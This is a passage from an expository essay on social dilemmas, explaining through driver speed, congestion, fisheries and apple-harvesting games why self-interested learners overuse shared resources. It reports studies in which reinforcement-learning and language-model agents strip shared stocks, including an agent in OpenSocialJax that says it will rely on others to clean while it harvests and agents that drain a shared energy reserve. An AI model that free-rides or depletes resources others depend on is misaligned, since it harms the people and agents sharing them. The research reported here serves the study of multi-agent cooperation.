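The evidence supports an effect of both average speed and the spread of speeds. But crash studies measure harm, not what each driver has to gain, and this leaves a gap in the argument for coordination. Suppose a driver gains 1 for each extra mile an hour, and the danger from mismatched speeds subtracts 0.1 times the square of the gap between their speed and everyone else's. The driver's best speed is then 5 miles an hour above the rest. Even if the others were sure to do 55, this driver would do 60, so a strong pull towards the speed of the traffic is not enough to make slow driving stable. The resulting climb in speeds is a tragedy of the commons if a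 higher average speed harms other people, even though every driver stays close to the speed of the traffic, and it is harmless if average speed does no harm. The dispute about average speed therefore matters more for the diagnosis than the dispute about the spread.

### Who bears the cost of speed

Fast driving can harm others without being excessive if drivers already pay for the harm. Tscharaktschiew (2020), in *Why are highway speed limits really justified?*, notes that faster cars burn more fuel, so their drivers pay more fuel tax, and the public gets the revenue. In calculations for Germany, this gain to the public outweighed the harm that a driver's speed does to others up to an average speed of around 120 kilometres an hour. The figure could be higher if drivers use some of the time they save to drive further. On this account, most German drivers already face close to the full cost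 of their speed.

The conclusion assumes that drivers judge correctly how much time they save, but people tend to overestimate this. When Tscharaktschiew allowed for such errors, the tax no longer covered the harm, and speed limits were well justified unless a gentler measure could correct the errors. The result probably does not hold in North America, where fuel taxes are much lower, and it can't apply to electric cars, which use no taxed fuel. It also depends on pricing the harm in full. The economists Stefan Bauernschuster and Christian Traxler argue in the University of Passau's *Speed limits in Germany improve health outcomes and protect our climate* that a limit also helps people who live near motorways.

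Restraint can mean keeping up with faster traffic rather than driving slowly. *Congestion Caused by Speed Differences*, by Verhoef, Rouwendal and Rietveld, models a single lane where nobody can overtake, so fast cars that catch up with a slow one have to follow it to the end of the road. If there is no queue to get onto the road, an additional slow driver always imposes a larger cost on others than an additional fast driver does, so the ideal toll is higher for slow drivers. The model counts only lost time, not crashes.

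### Fast drivers among slow driverless cars

*Effective Policies and Social Norms in the Presence of Driverless Cars* (Cabrales, Kendall and Sánchez, 2019) reports a laboratory experiment on the choice of speed. In each round, groups of 8 to 12 people chose to drive fast, to drive slowly or to let an automated car drive even more slowly. Driving fast earned £28 and driving slowly earned £14, but a driver who had an accident earned nothing. The automated car never had an accident, so choosing it always earned £7. The chance of an accident for manual drivers rose with the whole group's average speed, so each fast driver made the road more dangerous for every manual driver.

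For people who care only about their average earnings, going fast is best whatever the others do. Even if everyone else is fast, a fast driver has a 30% chance of £28, which is worth £8.40 on average, more than the certain £7 from the automated car. If everyone drove slowly, each would earn £9.80 on average, so the choice between fast and slow is the same kind of dilemma as the farms'. But many people would rather have the certain £7 than a gamble worth slightly more. For a cautious driver, the game can become chicken, where the best choice is to go fast when the road is calm and take the automated car when it is not.

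Without any policy, the 326 participants chose fast 47% of the time, slow 20% and automated 34%. The payoffs imply that a group earns most, about £11.40 each, when a little over half its members drive fast and the rest use automated cars. The mix that people chose was worth about £11.20 each, so self-interest cost the group little, but only because an accident in the laboratory cost no more than a round's pay.

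Cabrales and colleagues also tried three policies. Renaming the choices "reckless" and "safe" had no significant effect, and neither did a 25% chance of a £4 fine for driving fast. Under the third policy, participants could pay £1 each into a fund that set the size of the fine. Fast and automated driving both became slightly less common and slow driving rose to 24%, but average speed hardly changed. With fewer fast drivers, some people who would have used the automated car seem to have felt safe enough to drive themselves.

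The participants also guessed how the others would drive, which allows a rough version of the test for a coordination problem. In all four versions, people who expected more slow drivers were more likely to drive slowly themselves, although they had no monetary reason to. Cabrales and colleagues suggest that slow driving worked partly as a social norm. Another possible reason is that people who prefer to drive slowly assume others are like them. In the version without a policy, people who expected many fast drivers were less likely to drive slowly and more likely to choose the automated car or drive fast. Those who chose the automated car responded as players of chicken would, while those who drove fast did what they expected many others to do, so people with the same monetary payoffs can behave as if they were in different games.

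### Sorting trained policies into games

A learned policy does not come with a payoff table, so Leibo and colleagues worked out a way to build one from the agents' behaviour. They began with the four payoffs of a two-player game. R is the reward when both players cooperate, P is the punishment when both defect, T is the temptation payoff for defecting against a cooperator, and S is the "sucker" payoff for cooperating with a defector.

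The game is a social dilemma if it meets four conditions. Mutual cooperation must yield more than mutual defection (R > P), more than being exploited (R > S), and more than taking turns exploiting each other (2R > T + S). Players must also have a reason to defect, either greed (T > R), fear (P > S) or both. The three games in this section meet all four conditions but differ in the reason to defect.

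| Game | R: both slow | T: fast against slow | S: slow against fast | P: both fast | Greed (T > R) | Fear (P > S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared channel (in units of 1/144) | 18 | 20 | 15 | 16 | Yes | Yes |
| Two drivers on a winding road | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | No | Yes |
| Chicken at the bridge | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Yes | No |

The question at the start of this section, whether an agent would go slowly if it were sure the others would, tests for greed. If there is no greed, only fear can keep the agents fast, and assurance would remove that fear. If there is greed, a test for fear separates the prisoner's dilemma, where going fast is best whatever the others do, from chicken.

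To find these numbers for learned behaviour, Leibo and colleagues first trained some agents under conditions that encourage restraint and others under conditions that encourage greed. This gave them one set of policies to stand for cooperation and another for defection. Because cooperativeness comes in degrees, their general definition sorts policies by some measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks its rival, with one cut-off for cooperators and another for defectors. Policies in between belong to neither group. The researchers then drew policies from both sets, played them against each other for whole episodes and recorded the total rewards, repeating this until the averages settled. These averages are R, T, S and P. If they meet the conditions for a social dilemma, the original game is a sequential social dilemma, meaning one played out over many steps.

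Wolfpack, one of the two games Leibo and colleagues studied, contains a choice of speed. Two wolves chase a prey animal, and when one catches it, every wolf close enough gets a reward, which is larger if both are nearby. Some wolves learned to find each other first and hunt together, while others learned to find the prey and wait for their partner before catching it. A defecting wolf took the prey as soon as it could. By changing the size of the bonus for a joint catch and how close the second wolf had to be, Leibo and colleagues found versions of Wolfpack that were prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and games of chicken. The diagnosis therefore depends on how the environment is set up.

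*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition to describe a simulation in which agents built on language models privately decide how much to take from a shared stock that then regrows. Its analysis includes a sustainability threshold, the largest total harvest the stock can support, which is a natural place to draw the line between restraint and greed. If a stock doubles between harvests, for example, the group can take half of it each time and never run out.

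A payoff table built this way still omits how hard each policy is to learn. Both Wolfpack and the fruit-gathering game of Leibo and colleagues can produce a prisoner's dilemma. But when the researchers gave the agents larger neural networks, defection became more common in the fruit game and less common in Wolfpack. The larger networks were better able to learn the harder behaviour in each game, which was defecting by hitting a moving rival in the fruit game and cooperating by hunting as a pair in Wolfpack.

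## How independent learning leads agents to go too fast

On the shared channel, two agents do best as a group when each sends at 1/4, but their equilibrium is at 1/3. Agents can reach this equilibrium without solving for it. With many learning algorithms, an agent needs to know only whether going slightly faster would currently raise or lower its reward. It changes its speed a little in the better direction, then checks again. The change in reward per unit of extra speed is called the slope, or gradient, and the step size, or learning rate, determines how far the agent moves in response.

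If agent i sends at xᵢ and its partner at xⱼ, the slope of agent i's reward is 1 − 2xᵢ − xⱼ. Suppose both agents start at the optimum of 1/4 and use a step size of 0.1. The slope is 0.25, so each raises its rate by 0.025. The table shows the steps that follow.

| Step | Rate of each agent | Slope of its own reward | Payoff of each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.1250 |
| 1 | 0.2750 | 0.1750 | 0.1238 |
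| 2 | 0.2925 | 0.1225 | 0.1214 |
| 3 | 0.3048 | 0.0858 | 0.1190 |
| 4 | 0.3133 | 0.0600 | 0.1170 |
| Eventually | 0.3333 | 0 | 0.1111 |

Both payoffs fall at every step, although each agent always moves in the direction that raises its own payoff. If only one agent had taken the first step, its payoff would have risen from 0.125 to 0.1306. But its partner sped up too, which lowered that payoff by 0.0069, to below its starting value.

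The slope leaves out the loss to the other agent, which is xⱼ per unit of extra rate. If that loss were subtracted, the slope would be zero at the starting point and the agents would stay at 1/4. An independent learner can't account for the loss because it appears in the other agent's reward. Its own falling reward doesn't correct the mistake either, because the algorithm compares going faster with going slower under present conditions, and at every point before 1/3, going faster still earns more.

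Larger groups reach harmful speeds sooner. When ten agents each start at their optimum of 0.05, they jump to 0.095 in a single step, slightly past their equilibrium of 1/11. Each agent's payoff drops from 0.025 to less than 0.005.

Trained agents rarely start at the optimum, so their reward usually rises before it falls. Two agents that start at 0.05 on the channel earn more until they reach 1/4, and less after that. The apple-harvesting game shows a similar pattern. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019) reports that selfish agents do well early in training, but the group's return falls as they become more efficient and strip the trees earlier in each episode. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, the collective reward of self-interested learners also rose to a peak and then settled well below it.

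The same omission affects a lone learning agent whose actions harm people outside the game. In a simulation in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026), an agent can move fast and pollute heavily, move slowly and pollute less, or take a detour that lowers its own reward but reduces existing pollution. The agent uses Q-learning, which means it keeps a running estimate of the reward each action leads to and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. When those estimates include only the agent's own reward, it can settle on behaviour that is inefficient for society.

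### Why discounting often favours speed

Most algorithms also discount later reward, typically by about 1% per step, because training is less stable without discounting. Kwiatkowski, Kalogeiton and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds*, worked out how this affects walking speed. They trained simulated pedestrians and wanted them to walk at 1.33 metres a second, the speed at which a typical person uses the least energy per metre.

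In their simplified model, one pedestrian walks 8 metres in a straight line at a constant speed, and the simulation runs at 12 steps a second. The pedestrian receives 10 points on arrival and 1 point for each metre of progress. It loses a little for every simulation step before it arrives, and more for departing from 1.33 metres a second. Nobody else is present, so any hurry must come from the reward and the way the algorithm discounts it.

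At the intended speed the walk takes 73 steps, so with a discount factor of 0.99, the 10 points for arriving are worth 4.8 at the start. At the maximum speed of 2 metres a second, it takes 48 steps and the points are worth 6.2. Discounting therefore adds an incentive to hurry that the designers did not write into the reward.

Whether this changes the best speed depends on the penalty for departing from 1.33. If the penalty is proportional to the departure and large enough, the best speed stays at 1.33. If it is proportional to the square of the departure, the best speed is 1.39, and heavier discounting raises it further. A squared penalty is almost flat near 1.33, so walking slightly faster adds very little penalty but brings a clear gain from arriving sooner.

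Discounting can also make an agent too slow. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues used energy use alone as a negative reward, the best policy at a discount factor of 0.99 was to stand still, because walking uses extra energy immediately and the benefit of arriving comes later.

Kwiatkowski, Pettré and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to balance these effects. Their reward subtracts the energy used and adds a bonus for each metre of progress. If the bonus equals the least energy a person needs to walk a metre, the best speed is the same for every discount factor. The reward per second at speed v is then −1.26(v − 1.33)², which is zero at the ideal speed of 1.33 m/s and negative at any other. The discounted rewards at the ideal speed still add up to zero, so it remains the best.

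Discounting favours going faster when the bonus is large enough for walking at the ideal speed to make a profit, because the agent then collects the profit sooner. With a smaller bonus, every metre makes a loss, and discounting favours going slower to postpone it. Agents that harvest, send data or sell products usually profit from acting, so discounting will mostly push them to go faster.

Discounting also reduces the value of letting a resource regrow. Suppose a fish left in a lake becomes two fish. At a discount factor of 0.99, two fish 50 steps from now are worth 1.21 fish today, but two fish 100 steps from now are worth only 0.73. If regrowth takes 100 steps, a learner does better by catching the fish immediately, even if no other agent fishes there. Overuse therefore doesn't always indicate a conflict between agents.

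Independent learners can avoid a tragedy of the commons if they are patient enough, at least when two agents interact repeatedly. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which two Q-learners repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation was high when the learners revised their estimates slowly and gave future reward a lot of weight. They sustained cooperation by repeating choices that had turned out well and changing those that had not. Short-sighted learners cooperated less, and those that also gave little weight to past experience mostly defected.

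### How exploration can lock in the fast outcome

A learner has to explore, which means trying actions whose results it does not yet know. While one agent explores, the others have a partner that acts partly at random. This matters in the stag hunt on the winding road, where driving slowly is the better choice only if the other driver is slow more than two-thirds of the time.

Driving slowly is the worse reply to a partner that drives fast on more than a third of its trips. Two beginners that choose speeds at random each drive fast half the time, so both learn to drive fast. Even a partner that has learned to drive slowly goes fast too often if it still picks a random speed on more than two-thirds of its trips. By the time both drivers stop exploring, each may face a fast partner and have no reason to slow down.

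Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021) proved in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* a limit on how often learners reach the better equilibrium. Their theorem covers two agents that each follow the gradient of their own reward, starting from cooperation probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With the payoffs of the winding road, they reach the better equilibrium with probability at most 5/9.

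The actual chance of ending up slow is lower. Learners that take very small steps end up slow only when their initial probabilities of going slowly add up to more than 4/3, which happens in 2 of 9 cases. Untrained neural networks often give each action about the same probability. Two drivers that start this way have probabilities of going slowly that add up to about 1, so they learn to go fast.

Tang and colleagues also ran experiments with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular algorithm that follows the slope of reward while limiting the size of each change. In their stag hunt, two cooperators earned 4 each and two defectors earned 1 each. If only one agent defected, it earned 3 and the cooperator lost between 5 and 100. The agents rarely learned to cooperate, and did so less often as this loss grew.

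Exploration can also destroy cooperation that agents have already learned. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, analysed a smooth version of Q-learning in a stag hunt. They started two agents near the better equilibrium, increased exploration and then reduced it to zero. Enough exploration by just one agent moved both to the risk-dominant equilibrium, and they stayed there. The explorer's random actions make defection the best reply for its partner. When the explorer stops exploring, its partner is already defecting, so it defects too.

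The same process helps when the risk-dominant equilibrium is also the better one, because exploration can then move agents out of a poor outcome. Leonardos and Piliouras proved that exploration can produce arbitrarily large gains or losses. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017) explains that agents tend towards the risk-dominant equilibrium in a symmetric two-player stag hunt because more starting points lead to it than to the other equilibrium.

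The outcome also depends on the learning rule. In *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), agents played a stag hunt with two stages. When they played best replies with occasional mistakes, they drifted towards the risk-dominant equilibrium, as the drivers in the previous section did. The theory predicts that a rule designed to find outcomes better for everyone would lead them to the other equilibrium.

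Accepting a lower return can be worthwhile if it protects agents against changes in a partner's behaviour. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) trained agents with different degrees of risk aversion in a stag hunt played over many steps. The most cautious pairs earned a team return of about 20, compared with about 60 for the least cautious. But when the researchers disturbed the partner's behaviour, the cautious agents kept most of their return, while the others lost much of theirs.

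Early training can leave agents with fast habits even when they are not stuck in a poor equilibrium. In one scenario from the 2023 crowd study, 20 pedestrians had to get past a moving car. Agents that first trained on a reward that encouraged progress and penalised only excessive speed learned to rush in front of the car. Switching them later to an energy-based reward did not teach them to wait. Agents that trained on the energy-based reward from the start waited or walked behind the car. They scored 85 on a measure of energy use, where lower is better, while the agents that had switched scored 111.

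### Late damage and changing partners

On the channel, only the immediate damage to its own data stops an agent from going even faster. If the agent ignored that damage as well as the damage to others, it would keep speeding up until the channel was full and nobody earned anything.

A learner may make roughly that mistake when damage arrives late. Each farm at the well gains 3 by pumping fast for a day and bears 2 of the cost. Suppose this cost arrives as 0.02 a day over the next hundred days, and the farm's income also varies by about 1 a day for unrelated reasons. The gain is three times the usual daily variation, so the farm can detect it after a single trial. The loss is spread over a hundred days of variation, so the farm would need about 225 trials to detect it equally clearly. Discounting by 1% a day also shrinks the loss from 2 to about 1.3.

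The games that Hughes and colleagues used had delayed effects of this kind by design. In one, waste gradually fills an aquifer, which makes apples appear more slowly. An agent has to stop picking apples to clean the aquifer, and the benefit comes later and goes to everyone.

Agents built on language models can have similar trouble working out what caused their rewards. In a river-cleaning task in *OpenSocialJax* (2026), each agent saw only the apples it had collected. With nearly every model, fewer agents cleaned as the trials went on. The paper suggests that agents credited their high rewards to harvesting and overlooked how much the group's cleaning had contributed. One agent wrote that it could rely on the others to clean while it focused on harvesting.

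While an agent learns the effects of its own actions, the other learners are changing too. Cui, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Congestion Games with Bandit Feedback*, point out that this makes the environment unstable for each learner. Suppose both agents on the channel send at 0.275, and one slows down to 0.25 just as the other speeds up to 0.2925. The slower agent's payoff drops by 0.0094, but only 0.005 of this comes from slowing down. If it attributes the whole drop to its own choice, it will estimate that slowing down reduces its payoff almost twice as much as it does.

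This confusion can also favour restraint. When both agents speed up together, both payoffs fall, and an agent that only compares its reward before and after may conclude that it should slow down. So learning is less reliable when the other agent is also changing its speed, but this doesn't always make agents faster. Ignoring the harm they do to others pushes agents towards speed more consistently, because it does so even when every agent measures exactly how its own speed affects its own reward.

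### What convergence theory guarantees

Researchers have proved that independent learners converge in some games. The best-understood case is a potential game, in which a single function, the potential, changes by the same amount as an agent's payoff whenever that agent alone changes its action. Learners that each follow their own reward are therefore all adjusting their actions to increase the same function, and its maxima are equilibria.

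The hill need not have its peak where the group does best. For two agents on the channel, the potential is

x₁ + x₂ − x₁² − x₂² − x₁x₂,

while the group's total payoff is

x₁ + x₂ − x₁² − x₂² − 2x₁x₂.

The potential and the total payoff differ only in the last term, the harm from sharing the channel, which appears once in the potential and twice in the total. As the agents move from 1/4 to 1/3, learning raises the potential from 0.3125 to 0.3333, as the theory predicts, but their total payoff falls from 0.25 to 0.2222.

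In the stag hunt on the winding road, the potential is also higher when both drivers are fast than when both are slow. A driver gains 2 by switching from slow to fast when the other is fast, but only 1 by switching from fast to slow when the other is slow. The potential depends on these gains, not on how much the drivers earn in each equilibrium.

Every congestion game, in which the payoff from a resource depends on how many agents use it, is a potential game. Cui and colleagues gave a learning method for such games in which each agent sees only its own actions and rewards. They proved that the agents at least once reach an approximate Nash equilibrium, where no agent could gain more than a small amount by changing its strategy alone. Their worst-case bound on the number of rounds grows with the twelfth power of the number of agents, so doubling the number of agents multiplies the bound by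 4,096.

Similar results cover potential games played over many steps. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (2025) summarises how the bounds have improved. Under an early bound, halving the permitted error required up to 64 times as many rounds of learning. For a variant called natural policy gradient, halving the error requires about four times as much experience. None of these results guarantees that the agents will reach a good equilibrium.

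The guarantees also depend on small steps. With a step size of 0.1, twenty agents on the channel never settle and end up alternating between sending nothing and sending twice what the channel can carry. This happens because each agent responds sensibly to the congestion it has just seen, but they all respond at once.

Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, proved how much delay this can cause when a large population chooses between two identical roads. The equilibrium is an even split, which is also the best outcome. But if the learners respond too strongly, most of the traffic switches back and forth between the roads. When delay grows with the fourth power of traffic, the average delay can approach 16 times the optimum. To keep the even split stable, the learning rate must be 16 times smaller when the number of drivers doubles,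 so drivers who don't know how many others there are have no easy way to choose it.

Learners can also do better than the price of anarchy suggests. Piliouras and colleagues show that some of the equilibria behind the worst-case bounds are unstable, so learners move away from them. *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (2014) proposes an average price of anarchy, which weights each equilibrium by the share of starting points that lead to it. In the games it studied, this average stayed small even where the worst equilibrium was very bad. For the drivers on the winding road, the price of anarchy is 2, but if 2/9 of the starting points lead to slow driving, the average is about 1.6. This average treats all starting points as equally likely, so it understates the loss for learners that begin by choosing at random.

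### Ten learning cars on two routes

Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, tested standard algorithms in a traffic simulator. Every day, 22 drivers travelled between the same two points, either by a short route where they had to give way or by a longer one where they had priority. The cars chose a route, not a driving speed, but each tried to arrive as soon as possible.

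The simulated human drivers had two equilibria. Trips averaged 53 seconds when all of them took the short route and 66 seconds when all took the long route. In both cases, no driver could save time by switching alone. Being stuck on the long route would therefore be a coordination failure, not a tragedy of the commons.

After 200 simulated days, the researchers replaced some of the human drivers with cars that learned from their own travel times. A single learning car quickly found the best route with every algorithm they tried. They then replaced ten drivers and tested seven algorithms for 8,000 days, or about 22 years of daily trips. Only the two algorithms based on PPO settled on a stable solution. These took roughly 1,000 days to reach the long-route equilibrium and much longer to return to the short-route one. With the other five algorithms, the cars kept switching between the routes.

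Human drivers' trips also took longer. In the runs that began with everyone on the short route, their average trip took between 66 and 72 seconds with the five algorithms that failed to settle. The learning cars did no better, at 68 to 72 seconds. With the two successful algorithms, human drivers averaged 51 and 56 seconds after training, close to the original 53.

When everyone began on the long route, human drivers' trips were slightly shorter if the learning cars kept switching routes. They averaged 60 to 61 seconds, compared with about 62.5 seconds when the learning cars stayed on the long route. The learning cars' trips grew from about 70 seconds to between 78 and 84. Unsettled learning therefore does not always harm human drivers, but it harmed them considerably when traffic had been running well.

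The problem appeared with as few as three to five learning cars. When human drivers could also adapt, by switching routes with a probability of 10%, the two PPO-based algorithms still settled, but traffic moved from the short-route equilibrium to the long-route one. The average human trip rose to between 74 and 78 seconds.

Psarou and colleagues conclude that training such cars on real roads could disrupt traffic for years, and that current simulators are not realistic enough to replace it. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, since it used one tiny network with identical trips every day. One of their tests with centralised training produced an average of 39.5 seconds, well below the supposed optimum of 53, which casts some doubt on that benchmark. But the failures are more striking in such a simple task, where the ten cars had only 1,024 possible combinations of routes, few enough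 to check one by one.

An algorithm that settles well in one game can lead to a poor outcome in another. In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026), PPO agents that learned from their own rewards consistently settled into over-harvesting in the apple game. Agents using a form of Q-learning, which had failed to settle in the traffic experiment, went through the same collapse but later recovered.

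## Harvesting faster than a resource regrows

A shared channel recovers as soon as agents slow down, but a fish stock or a pasture has to grow back. A common model gives the regrowth in each round as

rS(1 − S/K),

where S is the stock, K is the most that the environment can hold, and r is the growth rate of a very small stock. A small stock adds little because there is little to reproduce, and a nearly full one adds little because it is running out of room. Regrowth is greatest at half capacity, where it equals rK/4. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, trace the use of this curve in fisheries to Milner Schaefer's work of 1954, the year of Gordon's paper.

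Suppose K is 100 and r is 0.4. A stock of 50 regrows 10 a round, so four agents that take 2.5 each can continue forever. If they take 3 each, the stock falls by 2 in the first round. It then regrows slightly less than before, so the next loss is slightly larger.

| Round | Stock at the start | Regrowth | Total harvest | Change in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 10.0 | 12 | −2.0 |
| 5 | 41.8 | 9.7 | 12 | −2.3 |
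| 10 | 28.0 | 8.1 | 12 | −3.9 |
| 13 | 13.7 | 4.7 | 12 | −7.3 |
| 14 | 6.4 | 2.4 | 8.8 (all that is left) | −6.4 |

The stock takes nine rounds to fall from 50 to 28 and only five more to run out. By then the agents have taken 165 between them. A group that held back would have taken only 140, but it would overtake them in round 17 and stay ahead. An agent that watches only its own harvest gets no warning, because it collects its full 3 in every round until the last.

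Harvesting exactly the maximum leaves no room for error. If a bad season cuts the stock to 45, it regrows only 9.9, and a group that still takes 10 will slowly deplete it. Four agents that take 2.4 each harvest 4% less than the maximum, but they can keep the stock at 60, where it regrows 9.6. If the stock then drops to 45, it recovers, because at any level between 40 and 60 it regrows more than they take.

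### How much patience restraint needs

As with the fish in the lake, an impatient agent can do best by harvesting all of a stock, even when no other agent shares it. In this example, a unit left in the stock becomes at most 1.4 units in the next round, so a sole owner with a discount factor below about 0.71 would take everything. One with a discount factor of 0.95 would keep the stock at about 43.

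Sharing the stock makes restraint harder. Suppose four agents keep it at 50 by taking 2.5 each per round. After regrowth there are 60 units, so an agent that takes everything the other three leave gets 52.5 once and nothing afterwards. If it holds back, it gets 2.5 every round, which is worth 2.5/(1 − δ) with discount factor δ. Holding back is at least as good only if δ is about 0.952 or more. With a hundred agents the threshold rises to about 0.998, because each has a much smaller share of the future harvest but could take almost as much at once.

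With slightly less patience, the four agents could still sustain a smaller stock, but with a discount factor below about 0.91 they could not sustain any. At 0.85, a sole owner would still conserve part of the stock, while four agents would strip it, which is a tragedy of the commons. More patient agents face a coordination problem instead, as on the shared channel. They could sustain a stock, but a rush to grab everything is still an equilibrium, because an agent that expects the others to take whatever is left gains nothing by leaving some.

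A limit on harvesting speed reduces the temptation to cheat. If no agent can take more than 3 a round, and all of them take 3 once one does, an agent that cheats gains at most 0.5 a round for about 14 rounds. The threshold then falls to about 0.88.

### Conflict and territory in the apple games

More patient agents are not always more restrained. In Gathering, a game by Leibo and colleagues, two agents move around a grid and collect apples for a reward of 1 each. Every apple reappears a fixed time after an agent takes it, however many are left. Each agent can also fire a beam, which earns no reward directly but temporarily removes its rival from the game after two hits.

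Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to reappear and how long an agent stayed out of the game after being hit. They trained the agents for 40 million steps and measured aggression by how often they fired while both agents were in play. Agents fired often where apples were scarce or where a hit removed a rival for a long time, and less where apples were plentiful. These differences appeared early in training, and later changes in the firing rate were almost always increases.

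In Gathering, agents with a higher discount factor became more aggressive. Leibo and colleagues think this is because aiming at a rival takes time now but brings extra apples later. Agents cannot damage the supply of apples, so even those that value future rewards have no reason to harvest less. The game therefore shows conflict over a scarce resource, not depletion.

The apple game of Perolat and colleagues does have a stock to protect, since an apple grows back only if others remain nearby. Twelve agents shared the orchard, and the researchers tracked four measures. Efficiency was the total harvest, and equality was how evenly the agents shared it. Sustainability was the average time at which agents collected apples, which falls when they strip the orchard early. A hit removed an agent for 25 steps, and peace measured how much time agents spent in play. The group went through three phases.

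| Phase | Training episodes | What the agents did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naivety | Up to about 900 | Moved at random, then learned to head for dense patches and stopped using the beam | Harvest close to the highest they ever reached |
| Tragedy | About 900 to 1,500 | Harvested as fast as they could | Orchard bare about halfway through an episode, and at worst less than half the harvest of untrained agents |
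| Maturity | From about 1,500 | Removed one another from play, first when apples were scarce and later when they were plentiful | Harvest slightly above its original level, but much less peace |

Further experiments support the explanation that the orchard recovered because fewer agents were harvesting at once. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents learned much less sustainable policies. A single agent with a small map to itself learned to harvest almost perfectly, so the learning algorithm could produce restrained policies. When only one of the twelve agents had a beam, that agent used it to keep the others out of part of the map, harvested that part sustainably and collected more apples than they did. Harvests became less equal on maps where agents could easily defend a region. The agents never learned to share the orchard, but those that could exclude others gained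 something like the incentives of a sole owner.

Agents trained to serve their own interests can deplete a resource less often than agents that move at random. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, placed four agents among three apple trees, each of which disappeared permanently once the agents had stripped it. Agents trained only to collect apples for themselves ate the last apple in 25 of 50 test episodes. Agents that moved at random did so in all 50, and collected fewer apples. The researchers also removed apples early in each episode to test how well the agents coped, so greed was not the only cause of collapse. Agents trained with a reward that also reflected the state of the group and its trees ate the last apple in only 6 of 50 episodes.

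### GovSim and the first language-model fisheries

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, studied this problem in agents built on language models. In their simulation, GovSim, five copies of one model fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100, so the group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely. Fishing ends if the stock falls below 5 tons, and a run succeeds if the stock lasts 12 months. Two other scenarios use the same arithmetic for a pasture and a polluted river.

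The best of the fifteen models, GPT-4o, succeeded in 53% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 47% and GPT-4 Turbo with 40%. Most of the weaker models emptied the resource in the first month. Each of their agents caught about 20 tons, but could have caught 120 over a year with restraint. All of these models are long out of date, so the success rates matter less than what the follow-up tests suggest about the causes.

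Talking reduced overuse by 21%, but the agreements were fragile. When a selfish newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents that had been given three months to settle on a rule, the success rate fell from 53% to 33%.

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) reports that the stock also lasted longer when one sentence was added to the instructions, telling each agent that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. The sentence did not change anyone's payoff, so its effect suggests that many agents had not worked out what would happen if the others behaved the same way. It also suggests that greed alone does not explain the early collapses, in which every agent lost most of its possible catch.

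### An energy reserve that agents drained

*Draining the Energy Commons* lets us compare what newer models did with what patient, self-interested agents would have done. Four copies of one model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or Grok 4.3) each managed the electricity of one user. Each user's demand was 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night, of which 3 kWh was flexible use that the user could go without. Each user also had 7.25 kWh left over from the day, which could be stored in the user's own battery or added to a shared reserve. This left each user about 2.75 kWh short, or 11 kWh across all four. The agents could draw on the reserve or cut flexible use, and they had to buy any remaining electricity they needed from the grid at a high cost.

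The reserve held up to 60 kWh, started at 30 and refilled according to the regrowth formula above. Heavy use slowly reduced its capacity. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues kept demand at 11 kWh and changed only r, which set the peak regrowth at 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh a round. They instructed each agent to keep its own supply going throughout the run. They warned the agents that drawing heavily would reduce future capacity for everyone, but did not ask them to preserve the reserve or to cooperate. Agents could not communicate or see what the others had drawn, and they did not know that a run would last 24 rounds.

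The main measure was the reserve gap, defined as how far the reserve was below half its capacity at the end of each round, as a fraction of half capacity, averaged over the run. A gap of 0 means the reserve never ended a round below half capacity, and a gap of 1 means it ended every round empty. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Model | Demand 20% below peak regrowth | Demand equal to peak regrowth | Demand 10% above | Demand 20% above |
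|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 |

All three models preserved the reserve when demand was at or below peak regrowth, and overdrew it when demand was higher. For each model, every run with demand 10% above the peak had a larger gap than every run with demand at the peak. With demand 20% above the peak, the average reserve fell below half its capacity between rounds 5 and 7, and agents emptied it almost completely in 29 of the 30 runs. The agents that drained the reserve then paid for grid electricity themselves, buying at least 93% of it in the second half of the run.

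They could have avoided this with fairly small cuts. With demand 20% above the peak, the four agents together exceeded what the reserve could replace by about 1.8 kWh a round. Each needed to give up less than half a kWh of the 3 kWh it could go without.

Higher reasoning effort cut Gemini's gap from 0.455 to 0.102 but did not significantly change those of GPT and Grok. When the researchers sped up regrowth and raised demand to keep it 20% above the peak, the gaps grew to 0.63 for GPT and Gemini and 0.72 for Grok.

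### Tragedy, coordination failure or short-sightedness?

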